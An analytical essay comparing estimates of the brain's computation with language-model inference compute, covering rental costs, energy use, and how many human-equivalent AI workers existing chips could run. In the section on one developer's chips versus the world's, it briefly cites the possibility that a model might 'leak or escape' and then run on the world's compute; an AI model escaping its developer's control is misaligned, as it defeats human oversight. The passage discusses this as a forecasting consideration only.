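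This is fairly good evidence that the software and analysis tasks models already do can be done with less than 10^15 FLOP/s. It doesn't contradict Carlsmith, who argued that 10^15 was probably enough and left open whether much less would do. It does count against treating his midpoint as the minimum computation for skilled mental work. The evidence that these tasks can be done with less than 10^13 FLOP/s is weaker, because the estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.7 range from below to above that figure. The evidence is also weaker for GPT-6 Astra's week-long tasks, because neither the model's size nor the number of tokens it used is public.

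The comparison is between a model's computation for a task and the computation of a whole brain, only part of which goes into the task. While a programmer fixes a bug, their brain also interprets a moving visual scene, keeps them upright, controls their hands and listens for the phone. If a tenth of the brain's computation went into the programming, an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain would imply 10^14 for the task. GPT-5's task-based range extends slightly above that figure. The tenth is only an illustration, but a model could use far less computation than a whole brain without being more efficient at the work itself.

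Software tasks therefore can't show that 10^14 FLOP/s would also be enough for a person's vision and movement. They also don't test lifelong learning. METR's tasks are self-contained and suit a newcomer, so they leave out what an employee learns over months or years in a job. Today's models mostly keep their weights fixed, and a system that kept updating them as it worked would need extra computation that the token counts don't include.

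Models also fall short of people on some mental work that depends on judgment, which METR's newer tests include. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tokens can't be converted into hours of human work for tasks like these, because no known number of tokens produces work as good as a person's.

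### Paying in tokens

One reply is that a model's low FLOP per token is misleading, because the model uses more tokens, which offsets the computation saved on each one. A person might see at once which part of a program is broken, while a model tries several explanations, writes out its reasoning and checks each one.

This is a good objection to the word rates, which allow the model no more tokens than a person has thoughts. It is weaker against the task rates, because they already include the extra tokens. GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as the thinking rate allows, but its total was still below 10^15 FLOP/s.

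The objection matters more for work that models can't yet do well. Suppose a model like GPT-5 could match people at a difficult kind of judgment, but needed 1,000 tokens for each token of human thought. At Epoch AI's figure for human thinking speed, it would process 8,400 tokens per second and need between 8×10^14 and 5×10^15 FLOP/s, which is around or above the midpoint of the brain range. Nobody knows whether the multiplier for such work would be 1,000, or whether extra tokens would help at all. Epoch AI points out that people can do many tasks that current systems can't do however much inference compute they use. Those tasks may need a larger model, different training or a way to learn on the job, any of which could change the FLOP per token as well as the number of tokens.

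## What an hour of brain-scale compute costs in money and electricity

At late-2026 prices, renting enough chips to supply 10^15 FLOP/s, the midpoint of the brain range, costs about $3 to $19 an hour with FP8 arithmetic. The bottom of the range costs pennies an hour, and the top costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. The calculation is:

cost per hour = FLOP/s required ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization) × hourly price of a chip

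### Renting a brain's worth of arithmetic

The B200, an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, is a good chip to price because many cloud companies rent it out. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average rent of $3.68 an hour for April 2026. According to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the data firm Silicon Data found that the B200's spot price was 28% higher in November than in May. Applying that increase to the April average gives roughly $4.70 an hour. This estimate is approximate because it combines two firms' measurements and assumes that prices barely moved between April and May. It may also be slightly out of date, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late November.

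A Blackwell GPU has a dense peak of about 10 petaFLOP/s at FP4, 5 at FP8 and 2.5 at BF16. B200s on ordinary server boards are about a tenth slower than those in GB200 racks, but the table below doesn't include this difference. The two utilizations are the ends of the range Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5. For example, 10^15 FLOP/s at FP8 and 30% utilization takes 10^15 ÷ (5×10^15 × 0.3), or two thirds of a chip, which costs $3.13 an hour.

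| Format | Utilization | 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 30% | $0.02 | $1.57 | $157 |
| FP4 | 5% | $0.09 | $9.40 | $940 |
| FP8 | 30% | $0.03 | $3.13 | $313 |
| FP8 | 5% | $0.19 | $18.80 | $1,880 |
| BF16 | 30% | $0.06 | $6.27 | $627 |
| BF16 | 5% | $0.38 | $37.60 | $3,760 |

A software engineer earns perhaps $50 to $100 an hour. In every row, compute at the midpoint of the brain range costs less than this wage, and compute at the top costs more. At FP8, $25 an hour buys 8×10^15 FLOP/s at 30% utilization and 1.3×10^15 at 5%. Whether brain-scale compute is cheaper than a worker therefore depends mostly on which brain estimate is right, though utilization can also change the answer near the midpoint.

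The table covers only the cost of arithmetic. Storing 10^14 synapses would take 100 TB of memory, or nearly 540 of the GPUs in GB200 racks, which have about 186 GB each. At the B200's price, those GPUs would cost about $2,500 an hour, and storing 10^15 synapses would cost $25,000 an hour. A literal brain-sized network is affordable, if at all, only when many copies use the same weights. If 400 copies shared their weights, as in Cannell's case, each would cost about $32 an hour.

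### AI Impacts' range of $2 to $700 billion

In 2015 the same kind of calculation gave a range too wide to be much use. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) estimated that hardware with the brain's computing power cost between $2 and $700 billion an hour. It used a single hardware price, $3×10^-9 for each FLOP/s of capacity. Spread over five years of use, that is $7×10^-14 an hour. The two ends are:

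- Low: 10^13.5 FLOP/s × $7×10^-14 = $2 an hour
- High: 10^25 FLOP/s × $7×10^-14 = $700 billion an hour

The whole spread comes from the brain estimates, the highest of which is 300 billion times the lowest. The high end is also the upper limit of what most participants in the brain emulation workshop expected a copy of a brain to need, so the range probably covers both copying a brain and matching what it can do. At the same hardware price, an hour of computing at the rates in Carlsmith's later range would have cost between $0.70 and $7,000, with a midpoint of $70 on a logarithmic scale.

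AI Impacts also estimated that the price of FLOP/s had been falling tenfold every four years. At that rate, it would be about 560 times lower by late 2026. A rented B200 at full utilization is only about 75 times cheaper per FLOP/s than the 2015 figure at FP8, or 150 times at FP4. This comparison somewhat understates the drop in price, because rent also covers electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. Even so, prices have probably fallen more slowly than the old trend.

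In 2015, AI Impacts assumed the brain stores 10 to 100 TB, which would have cost $300 to $3,000 on disk, or at most seven cents an hour. The $2,500 an hour above is much higher because it covers memory fast enough to supply an accelerator with data, along with the attached chips, whose arithmetic units would be mostly idle.

### The argument that human-level AI will stay too expensive

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) treated the cost of compute as a central obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in semiconductor physics. They used the definition of AGI from the Open Philanthropy contest they were entering, which was AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They listed ten things that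 would have to happen by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%.

One of the ten is that running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for each human equivalent. They gave this a 16% chance, the lowest of any step. Their reasoning goes as follows:

- The brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s.
- An H100 delivers about 10^15 useful FLOP/s and might cost $2.50 an hour at large scale. Matching the brain therefore cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023.
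- Reaching $25 takes an improvement of about five orders of magnitude.
- Chips will probably improve by one or two orders of magnitude in FLOP/s per dollar, so the rest has to come from AI that needs far less computation than a brain.

The cost depends mostly on the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. At the same 2023 prices, Carlsmith's midpoint of 10^15 FLOP/s cost $2.50 an hour, a tenth of the threshold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s and add five orders of magnitude. Three account for the complexity of real neurons, based mainly on the single-neuron study by Beniaguev and colleagues. They add the other two because a neuron has to compute perhaps 100 times a second whether to fire, even if it fires only once in that second.

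Neither adjustment is very convincing. Carlsmith considered the same study without giving it much weight, and his range already allows for firing decisions far more often than 100 times a second. The essay places its figure near the top of the 10^15 to 10^21 range it attributes to Carlsmith, but he thought 10^15 was probably enough.

Their forecast for chips has been more accurate. They expected FLOP/s per dollar to improve by 10 to 100 times, based on a trend of about 27% a year continuing for 15 years. They noted that between the A100, NVIDIA's 2020 chip, and the H100, transistor density rose by only 50% and the price per transistor didn't fall at all. Makers of chips and chip-making equipment were also predicting slower progress.

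A 27% annual improvement would have multiplied FLOP/s per dollar by 2.3 between May 2023 and November 2026. Their figure of 10^15 useful FLOP/s for an H100 is about half its dense FP8 peak. If a B200 also reaches half its peak, then at $4.70 an hour it gives 1.3 times as many FLOP/s per dollar at FP8, and 2.7 times as many at FP4, as an H100 at the $2.50 an hour they expected at scale. The 2.3-fold increase from their trend falls between the two. Compared with an H100 at $4.76 an hour, the lowest cloud price they could find in 2023, the B200 gives about 2.5 times as many FLOP/s per dollar at FP8 and 5 times as many at FP4.

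Rents haven't fallen steadily either. In SemiAnalysis's index, the hourly rent for an H100 fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. But *The Great GPU Shortage*, also by SemiAnalysis, reports that one-year contract prices rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 as AI companies competed for chips. A forecast based on manufacturing costs can miss rental price swings of this size.

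Even at 2026 prices, their brain estimate of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s would cost $94,000 to $940,000 an hour to run on B200s at FP4 and half of peak throughput. The low end is almost 4,000 times the threshold, so their pessimism about cost would be justified if the first AGI needed that much computation.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought an AGI might need anything from a ten-thousandth of a brain's computation to 100,000 times as much. They were nearly certain that if AGI reached human cost by 2043, it would be because it needed much less computation than a brain. An AI in a call centre, for example, doesn't need a sense of smell or athletic reflexes. But an AGI might also need more than a brain, because engineers' early designs are often far less efficient than what evolution produced, as with muscles and photosynthesis. They put the chance of AGI needing a thousandth of a brain's computation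 or less at no more than about 20%. A thousandth of their lower figure for the brain is 10^17 FLOP/s, so Carlsmith's entire range lies within the part they considered unlikely.

If this step were certain, their estimate would rise to 2.5%, the product of the other nine probabilities, which is no longer under 1%. Cheap inference would also make it easier to build enough chips and power plants, a separate step they gave 46%. If both steps were certain, the estimate would be about 5%. Someone who rejects the cost argument entirely could therefore still think transformative AGI by 2043 is unlikely, but would need to rely on the other steps, such as robots, regulation and war.

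### GPT-5's price for an hour of programming

Language models allow a more direct test, because people can buy the work itself. Epoch AI estimated that when GPT-5 can do a programming task that takes a person an hour, using it costs $1 to $10. Epoch AI got this range by multiplying 100,000 to 1 million tokens by OpenAI's price of $10 per million output tokens. A software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour's work.

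This cost is well under the $25 threshold, but it doesn't complete the step in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument, because their threshold is for an AI that can do nearly all valuable work, and GPT-5 can't. The result is still evidence against their view of how much computation skilled work is likely to take. GPT-5 used an estimated 3×10^12 to 1.7×10^14 FLOP/s on these tasks, at least 600,000 times less than 10^20. A 16% chance now looks too low, although the work that models can't yet do might need much more computation.

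Failed attempts and time spent checking results reduce the saving. If half of all attempts fail and each costs the same, a success costs $2 to $20. An engineer paid $75 an hour who spends ten minutes checking the result adds $12.50, which can be more than the tokens cost.

More recent spending supports the same conclusion. SemiAnalysis's agents used $7 to $30 of Opus 4.7 tokens for an analyst's day of work, or about $1 to $4 an hour.

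A developer's price per token has to cover more than the arithmetic of generating it. It also covers reading the prompt, idle chip capacity and the developer's profit, and it may help pay for research and training. The price in the earlier table is for arithmetic alone and doesn't include a model. At GPT-5's estimated 1×10^11 to 6×10^11 FLOP per token, an hour at 10^15 FLOP/s would produce 6 million to 36 million tokens. These would cost $60 to $360 at OpenAI's price, while the chips to do the arithmetic rent for $3 to $19 at FP8.

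Multiplying a brain estimate by a token price would overstate the cost of brain-scale compute. A low token price also doesn't show that brain-scale compute is cheap, because the model may use far less compute than a brain. The token price is the relevant one when deciding whether to hire a person or use a model, because it is the price of a known piece of work. The price of brain-scale compute is useful only for AI that doesn't exist yet, and only if that AI needs about as much compute as a brain.

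### The brain's 20 watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, while an H100 can draw 700 and NVIDIA rates a Blackwell GPU in a GB200 at up to 1,200. But one chip isn't one brain, so a fair comparison needs the FLOP that each performs per joule of energy. (A watt is one joule per second.) At full speed the Blackwell GPU performs 8.3×10^12 FLOP per joule at FP4 and 2.1×10^12 at BF16. For the brain, the answer again depends on the estimate:

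| Brain estimate | Brain's FLOP per joule | Blackwell power to match it, FP4 | Blackwell power to match it, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 5×10^11 | 1.2 watts | 4.8 watts |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5×10^13 | 120 watts | 480 watts |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5×10^15 | 12,000 watts | 48,000 watts |

If the brain estimate is 10^13 FLOP/s, the chip is already more energy-efficient than the brain. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain is 6 times as efficient as the chip at FP4 and 24 times as efficient at BF16. At 10^17 FLOP/s, it is 600 to 2,400 times as efficient. Here the chip is assumed to be fully utilized, and the brain estimate is treated as the brain's output, which is a looser meaning than Carlsmith's.

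Most of the recent progress in energy efficiency has come from smaller number formats. At BF16, the Blackwell GPU performs only about 1.5 times as many FLOP per joule as the H100. Going from BF16 to FP4 quadruples the FLOP per joule, but engineers can't keep halving the number of bits.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered energy a harder problem than the cost of making chips, because it runs into physical limits. For instance, a conventional transistor at room temperature needs at least 60 millivolts for every tenfold change in current, which limits how far engineers can lower the voltage. They calculated that an AGI using 10^21 FLOP/s would need about a million H100s and use about $100,000 of electricity an hour. A hundred million such AGIs, at about a gigawatt each, would use roughly as much power as the Earth receives from sunlight.

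For the brain range, however, electricity is a minor expense. If the rest of the server and the cooling double a Blackwell GPU's power use to 2.4 kilowatts, its electricity costs $0.17 an hour at the $0.07 per kilowatt-hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used. That is less than 4% of the B200's rent. At FP8 and 30% utilization, electricity costs less than $25 an hour for any brain estimate up to about 2×10^17 FLOP/s. Electricity for a machine that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain, or 200 kilowatts, would cost $14 an hour.

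Some people argue that computers are already about as energy-efficient as people, because food captures sunlight so inefficiently that supplying a brain with 20 watts takes hundreds of times more solar energy than supplying a computer with the same power. This may matter when dividing land between crops and solar panels, but it doesn't make the computer's electricity cheaper, and it is a poor guide to how efficiently either one computes.

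### Does energy rule out superintelligence?

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) estimates the power needed to simulate a human brain on current computer designs. It extrapolates from a detailed simulation of mouse neurons by the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss research programme. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons used 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. Simulating a human brain's 10^11 neurons the same way would take 2.7 gigawatts and still run 30,000 times slower than a real brain.

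They compare this with 12 watts for a human brain and conclude that the brain is 9×10^8 times as efficient, or 2.7×10^13 times after correcting for speed. They then assume that a superintelligence has to outperform people by a factor of three, based on the difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees:

- To outperform one person: 12 watts × 2.7×10^13 × 3 = 9.7×10^14 watts
- To outperform all 8 billion people together: 7.8×10^24 watts

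The United States can generate about 1.2×10^12 watts, so even the smaller figure is about 800 times the country's capacity.

The calculation is wrong because 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25×10^8, a quarter of the stated ratio. After correction, the smaller figure is 200 times US capacity, so the conclusion would still hold.

Elsewhere in the paper, Stiefel and Coggan concede that a machine reproducing the brain's function without its precise biology might use 1,000 times less energy, but they say this would not solve the problem. For one person, it nearly would. It lowers their own figure to 9.7×10^11 watts, slightly below US capacity, and the corrected figure to a fifth of that capacity. The machine would still be absurdly expensive, but the paper is wrong to claim that no reasonable assumptions bring it within a large country's power supply.

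More fundamentally, researchers disagree about what intelligence requires. Stiefel and Coggan assume that a machine can equal human intelligence only by performing computations as complex as the brain's at the same rate, and they rule out clever programming as a shortcut. By their figures, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 4×10^23 FLOP/s, four million times the top of Carlsmith's range. Much of that computation would simulate biological detail that a machine might not need to do the same tasks.

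Anders Sandberg had made this reply in 2016, arguing that an AI built from scratch could work directly with higher-level representations instead of simulating billions of neurons firing, so its energy needs might have little to do with those of a brain or a copy of one. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic without imitating neurons and uses far less power than a person.

Language models fit Sandberg's view better. At the same assumed 2.4 kilowatts per GPU, a GB200 rack producing 400,000 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 uses about 0.4 joules per token. If K2.6 needs as many tokens as GPT-5 for an hour of programming, it averages 12 to 120 watts while matching one person's output, or roughly 40 to 400 watts with the longer prompts that coding agents use. These figures depend on an extrapolated serving speed and a guess about token use, but they would have to be billions of times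 too low to support Stiefel and Coggan's efficiency ratio.

Stiefel and Coggan would not accept the comparison, because they don't equate success in limited areas, such as writing text, with human intelligence. They want a machine to reproduce people's highest abilities, including acting independently and adapting to new situations. Nobody knows how much energy that would take. But programming doesn't require a full simulation of the brain's biology, and there is no particular reason to expect that the remaining abilities would.

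## How many human-equivalent AI workers existing compute could run

The chips OpenAI used for inference in 2025 could do the work of about 7 million people on tasks GPT-5 can do, by Epoch AI's estimate. If each worker needed 10^15 FLOP/s, the midpoint of the brain range, the same chips could run only about 100,000. All such counts come from one division:

number of workers = available FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s per worker

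Counts based on tokens similarly divide the tokens per second that the chips can generate by the tokens per second equivalent to one human worker. The result depends mostly on the estimate of FLOP/s per worker, because those estimates differ by at least four orders of magnitude, while outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has to within a factor of about two.

### OpenAI's compute in 2025

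In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 800,000 to 1.4 million, and assumed that 44% of them were running models for users. At 5% to 30% utilization, those 480,000 H100-equivalents perform about 10^25 useful FLOP a day. At GPT-5's estimated 1×10^11 to 6×10^11 FLOP per token, that is enough for roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

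A second calculation started from ChatGPT's usage, which was probably about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for other companies' use of OpenAI's models, that is 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two calculations gave a median of 19 trillion. This is at least plausible, since Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day.

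Epoch AI then divided by the tokens in an eight-hour human workday:

- At human thinking speed, a day is 240,000 tokens, which gives 80 million workers.
- At GPT-5's token use on software tasks, a day is 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

Its combined median is 7 million, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

The article contrasts this with the older approach of dividing compute by the brain's FLOP/s, which gives about 100,000 workers. It describes the gap as around 500-fold, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. A factor of 500 would imply about 50 million workers, which is closer to the result from thinking speed. The article doesn't show how it got that factor.

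Some of the remaining gap comes from different assumptions about working hours. The token count assumes that a person works eight hours a day, while the brain count assumes that each AI worker runs for 24. The table shows how many workers 10^25 FLOP a day could support under each assumption.

| FLOP/s per worker | Workers running all day | Workers doing eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 12 million | 35 million |
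| 10^14 | 1.2 million | 3.5 million |
| 10^15 | 120,000 | 350,000 |
| 10^16 | 12,000 | 35,000 |
| 10^17 | 1,200 | 3,500 |

If both estimates assume eight-hour days, the token estimate is 20 times the brain estimate. Seven million workers would each get about 5×10^13 FLOP/s, well within the range of brain estimates, so the two methods conflict much less than they appear to from the headline numbers. Using Byrnes's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s for a brain would give half as many workers as Epoch AI's median.

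Seven million AI workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but only a tiny fraction of the world's workforce. Epoch AI thinks that is too few to cause explosive economic growth, even if the AIs could fully replace people. They could matter more if they all worked on AI research, since the leading AI companies had only about 10,000 employees in total. However, GPT-5 couldn't have done most of those employees' work.

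### Copies of a newly trained model

Several forecasters have started instead from the chips that trained a model, which its developer can use to run copies once training is over. Davidson used this method to estimate that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4:

- Training took about 3×10^25 FLOP over 115 days, or 3×10^18 FLOP/s.
- GPT-4 had perhaps 500 billion parameters, so it needed 10^12 FLOP per token.
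- The training chips could therefore generate 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each.

Each copy uses 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of the brain range. At 10^15, the same chips would run 3,000 workers.

Davidson expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. He assumed that each new model would have ten times as many parameters and train on ten times as much data, so training would take 100 times as much compute but generating each token would take only ten times as much. But GPT-5 probably has fewer active parameters than he assumed for GPT-4. Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion tokens a day would be 22 million copies at his rate of tokens per copy, seven times his forecast for GPT-5, though it covers all of OpenAI's inference chips and his forecast was for one training cluster.

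Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that the compute used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. This assumes a very large training run. If each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a year of work takes 3×10^22 FLOP, so 300 million copies would take about 10^31 FLOP. That is 50 times the largest training run that Epoch AI projects to be possible in 2030. If each copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s, the total would still be five times that run.

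Aschenbrenner forecast perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon running at more than ten times human speed. He assumed that the cost per token would stay roughly flat as models improved, because GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release. But at his rate of 100 tokens a minute for human thinking, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025 already amounted to about 130 million people thinking around the clock, and GPT-5 didn't do the work of 130 million people. This doesn't refute his forecast, which was about AI that could do any remote job, but it shows that we can infer little about the work a model can do from the number of tokens it produces.

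### Comparing methods on the same projections

In 2024, participants in an AI safety course run by BlueDot Impact applied several of these methods to the same compute projections to estimate how many AIs could run when a developer first built one able to do virtually anything a human professional can. They took the largest training run that Epoch AI's model allowed for each year, assumed it lasted 100 days, and treated the same chips as available for inference afterwards. For 2030, this gives a training run of 1.9×10^29 FLOP, or 2.2×10^22 FLOP/s.

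| Method | Human-equivalents in 2030 |
|---|---|
| FLOP per token grows in proportion to training compute | 7,800 to 90,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s per worker | 22 million |
| Tokens per second per chip | 20 million to 225 million |
| FLOP per token stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion |

The ranges reflect word rates from typing speed up to Davidson's rate, taken as ten words per second. The last row uses only Davidson's rate, the most demanding.

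The highest count is almost 800,000 times the lowest. In the first method, they assumed that training compute would always be 900 billion times the FLOP per token, as it was for GPT-3. A bigger training run then means more chips but also proportionally more FLOP per token, so the number of workers never changes. They found this method the least convincing, and later evidence supports them, since Kimi K3 is far more capable than GPT-3 but needs fewer FLOP per token.

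The flat-cost method fits that history better, but it still seems to overestimate the number of workers. It allots each worker only about 3.6×10^12 FLOP/s because it uses a word rate, which leaves out the extra tokens that models use on a task.

The chip method starts from an estimate that an H100 could generate 256 tokens per second with GPT-4. It assumes that a 2030 model would have 100 times as many parameters and run at a hundredth of the speed, on the equivalent of 102 million H100s. If future chips also made better use of their memory bandwidth, the number of human-equivalent workers would rise to between 65 million and 750 million.

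They also considered models that need 10 to 100,000 times as many tokens as a person to do the same work. This correction makes sense for the token methods. They also applied it to the brain method, where it makes less sense, because 10^15 FLOP/s is supposed to be enough for the whole job however many tokens it takes.

Overall, they concluded that the first such AIs would number somewhere between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions. The average of all their figures across methods and years was 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. Those averages are hard to interpret because they combine different years and a few huge numbers dominate the 2.8 billion figure, so the table for a single year is more informative.

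### Copies that run faster than people

A company can use the same chips to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. If each copy counts as 50 people, this is 50 million human-equivalents. A more detailed table in the forecast lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. Dean assumes that humans think at ten words per second, so those copies would run at about 32 times human speed and amount to 19 million human-equivalents.

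The company would use only 6% of its compute for this, or the equivalent of about a million H100s. Dean expected it to need most of the rest for training, generating data and running the experiments that its AI researchers designed. At 10^15 FLOP/s per worker, a million H100s could run about a million workers at human speed, even if the chips ran at their full 16-bit throughput.

Dean based the number of copies on memory and bandwidth instead of FLOP/s. In one example, a model with 10 trillion parameters runs on 1,000 future inference chips, each with 17.8 TB of memory and 720 TB per second of bandwidth. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 5 TB of each chip's memory. Another 11 TB can hold the private memory of 440 copies. Each chip has to read all 16 TB for each step, so every copy generates 45 tokens per second. Together, the 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies.

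Alternatively, the company could spread the model over groups of ten chips and run only ten copies on each group. Each copy would generate 1,350 tokens per second, but only 1,000 copies would run in total. Making the copies 30 times faster reduces the total output by 93%, because so few copies share each reading of the weights. Multiplying a large number of copies by a high speed is therefore valid only if one arrangement of the chips can achieve both.

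Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly predicted in 2024 that the chips used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed estimate on models of the time, which could write a page in about 20 seconds.

The value of fast copies depends on the work. Fifty people can serve as many separate customers as one AI working at 50 times their speed. The AI could finish a proof much sooner than they could if each step depends on the last, but it gains much less from its speed if it has to wait for a laboratory experiment or a person's reply.

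### One developer's chips or the world's

Byrnes objected to the course participants' estimate because it counted only the developer's own chips. He thought the more important number was how many AIs could run on most of the world's compute, because the model might leak or escape, and competitors might soon build their own. Even if none of this happened, a company whose AI could do any remote job would earn so much from each chip that it could outbid every other customer for cloud computing. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run human-level AI whichever won.

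The participants replied that the early period could still last a while. Other customers have long-term contracts for many of the chips, and a government worried about theft might keep the model on its own machines. They expected only a few developers to be near the frontier, so they treated rival projects as a multiplier of up to four. Another commenter added that even a very profitable company needs time to find customers and raise money.

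Byrnes has the better argument about where the chips would end up, because none of these obstacles looks permanent. The developer's own stock of chips is the right one to count for the first months, and Byrnes agreed that it would matter if something decisive happened then.

Counting all the world's AI chips instead of only OpenAI's raises the number of workers by a factor of about 20. According to Epoch AI, buyers had 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute. This implies a world total of roughly 2×10^22 FLOP/s at BF16, compared with about 10^21 for OpenAI. At full utilization, the world's chips could run about 20 million workers at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or 200 million at the 10^14 that Byrnes prefers. Byrnes would also include consumer PCs. Dean forecasts that the largest companies will each control 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute by the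 end of 2027, which would reduce the factor of 20 to between five and seven.

Sharma estimated the world's machine-learning compute for 2024 from electricity use. Data centres drew about 47 gigawatts, of which perhaps 5% to 30% went to machine learning. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, and allowing for cooling, that power supports 1.8×10^21 to 1.1×10^22 FLOP/s, which Sharma converts to between 10^5 and 10^7 brain-equivalents. If the lower brain-equivalent figure uses the top of his range for the brain, 10^17 FLOP/s, it should be about 20,000. He stresses that these are limits on capacity, and that most computing doesn't resemble thought.

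### How economic and population models use 10^15 FLOP/s

Using a single divisor assumes that every kind of work needs the same amount of compute per worker. The economic model *GATE* (2025), also from Epoch AI, uses a different divisor for each task. It calculates the number of "digital workers" on a task by dividing the compute allocated to that task by the compute one worker would need for it.

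The easiest tasks need 10^15 FLOP per year (about 3×10^7 FLOP/s), based on software that reads printed characters. The requirement rises steadily on a logarithmic scale to 10^24 FLOP per year for the hardest tasks, or about 3×10^16 FLOP/s, with two orders of magnitude of uncertainty either way. *GATE* gets this upper figure by starting with Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 3×10^22 FLOP per year, and raising it by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient.

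This adjustment is reasonable as an allowance for inferior software, and it makes a large difference. The model starts with 10^28 FLOP per year available for running AI in 2025. If all of that compute went to the hardest tasks, it could support 10,000 workers, compared with about 320,000 at Carlsmith's figure. If it all went to tasks halfway up the scale, it could support about 320 million.

In practice, no number of chips would have let those 10,000 workers do the hardest tasks in 2025, because no model had enough training. *GATE* allows a model to make up for a limited shortfall in training compute with extra inference. By default, a model with a tenth of the training compute a task requires needs 100 times as much inference compute to do it as a sufficiently trained model. The multiplier can't exceed 100,000, so a model with less than about 1/300 of the required training compute can't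 do the task at all.

*GATE* also assumes that tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one kind of work limits the usefulness of other kinds. If a company still needs people to decide what to build and to persuade customers to buy it, going from one million AI programmers to two million would help little. The number of AI workers is therefore a poor guide to economic output unless we also know which tasks they can do.

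*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates the future number of AI systems with person-like traits, such as stable goals and a consistent personality. These might be virtual friends or assistants as well as workers. One of its two methods multiplies the world's future AI compute by the share that goes to such systems, then divides by the FLOP/s that each needs.

Shiller adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s as his benchmark for a human brain, but his main results use a much lower benchmark based on Llama-2 7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. Those results imply about 1.4×10^12 FLOP/s per mind, the compute needed to run that model at 100 tokens per second. In his moderate scenario, the world has 6×10^23 FLOP/s in 2030 and devotes 0.01% of it to digital minds. That could run 44 million digital minds on the Llama benchmark but only about 62,000 on the brain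 benchmark.

His other method estimates demand for each use separately and gives a median of 4.8 million digital minds in 2030 and 870 million in 2045. Shiller concludes that compute is unlikely to be a hard limit. That conclusion mostly holds under the brain benchmark, although digital minds would need a much larger share of compute. Running 4.8 million minds at 10^15 FLOP/s would take 0.8% of the world's compute in 2030, and running 870 million would take about 3% in 2045. Both shares are within the range he considers possible, 0.001% to 10%. The real shares could be lower, since he expects a virtual friend to be active for only about six hours a week.

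### The supply of tokens and the demand for them

Epoch AI's work on serving Kimi K2.6 provides the most concrete estimate of what existing chips could do. If every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025 ran this model, they could generate 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second in total, depending on prompt length. The table converts these totals into workers running nonstop, assuming K2.6 needs as many tokens per task as GPT-5. If each worker instead worked eight hours a day, the numbers would be three times as high.

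| Input and output tokens | Output tokens per second | Workers at human thinking speed | Workers at the rate for software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 2.4 billion | 72 million to 720 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 710 million | 22 million to 220 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 59 million | 1.8 million to 18 million |

The middle row of the last column is the best guide for coding agents. By comparison, the same chips running at FP4 and 40% utilization could support about 17 million workers if each needed 10^15 FLOP/s. Caching would raise the token-based counts, especially for the longest prompts.

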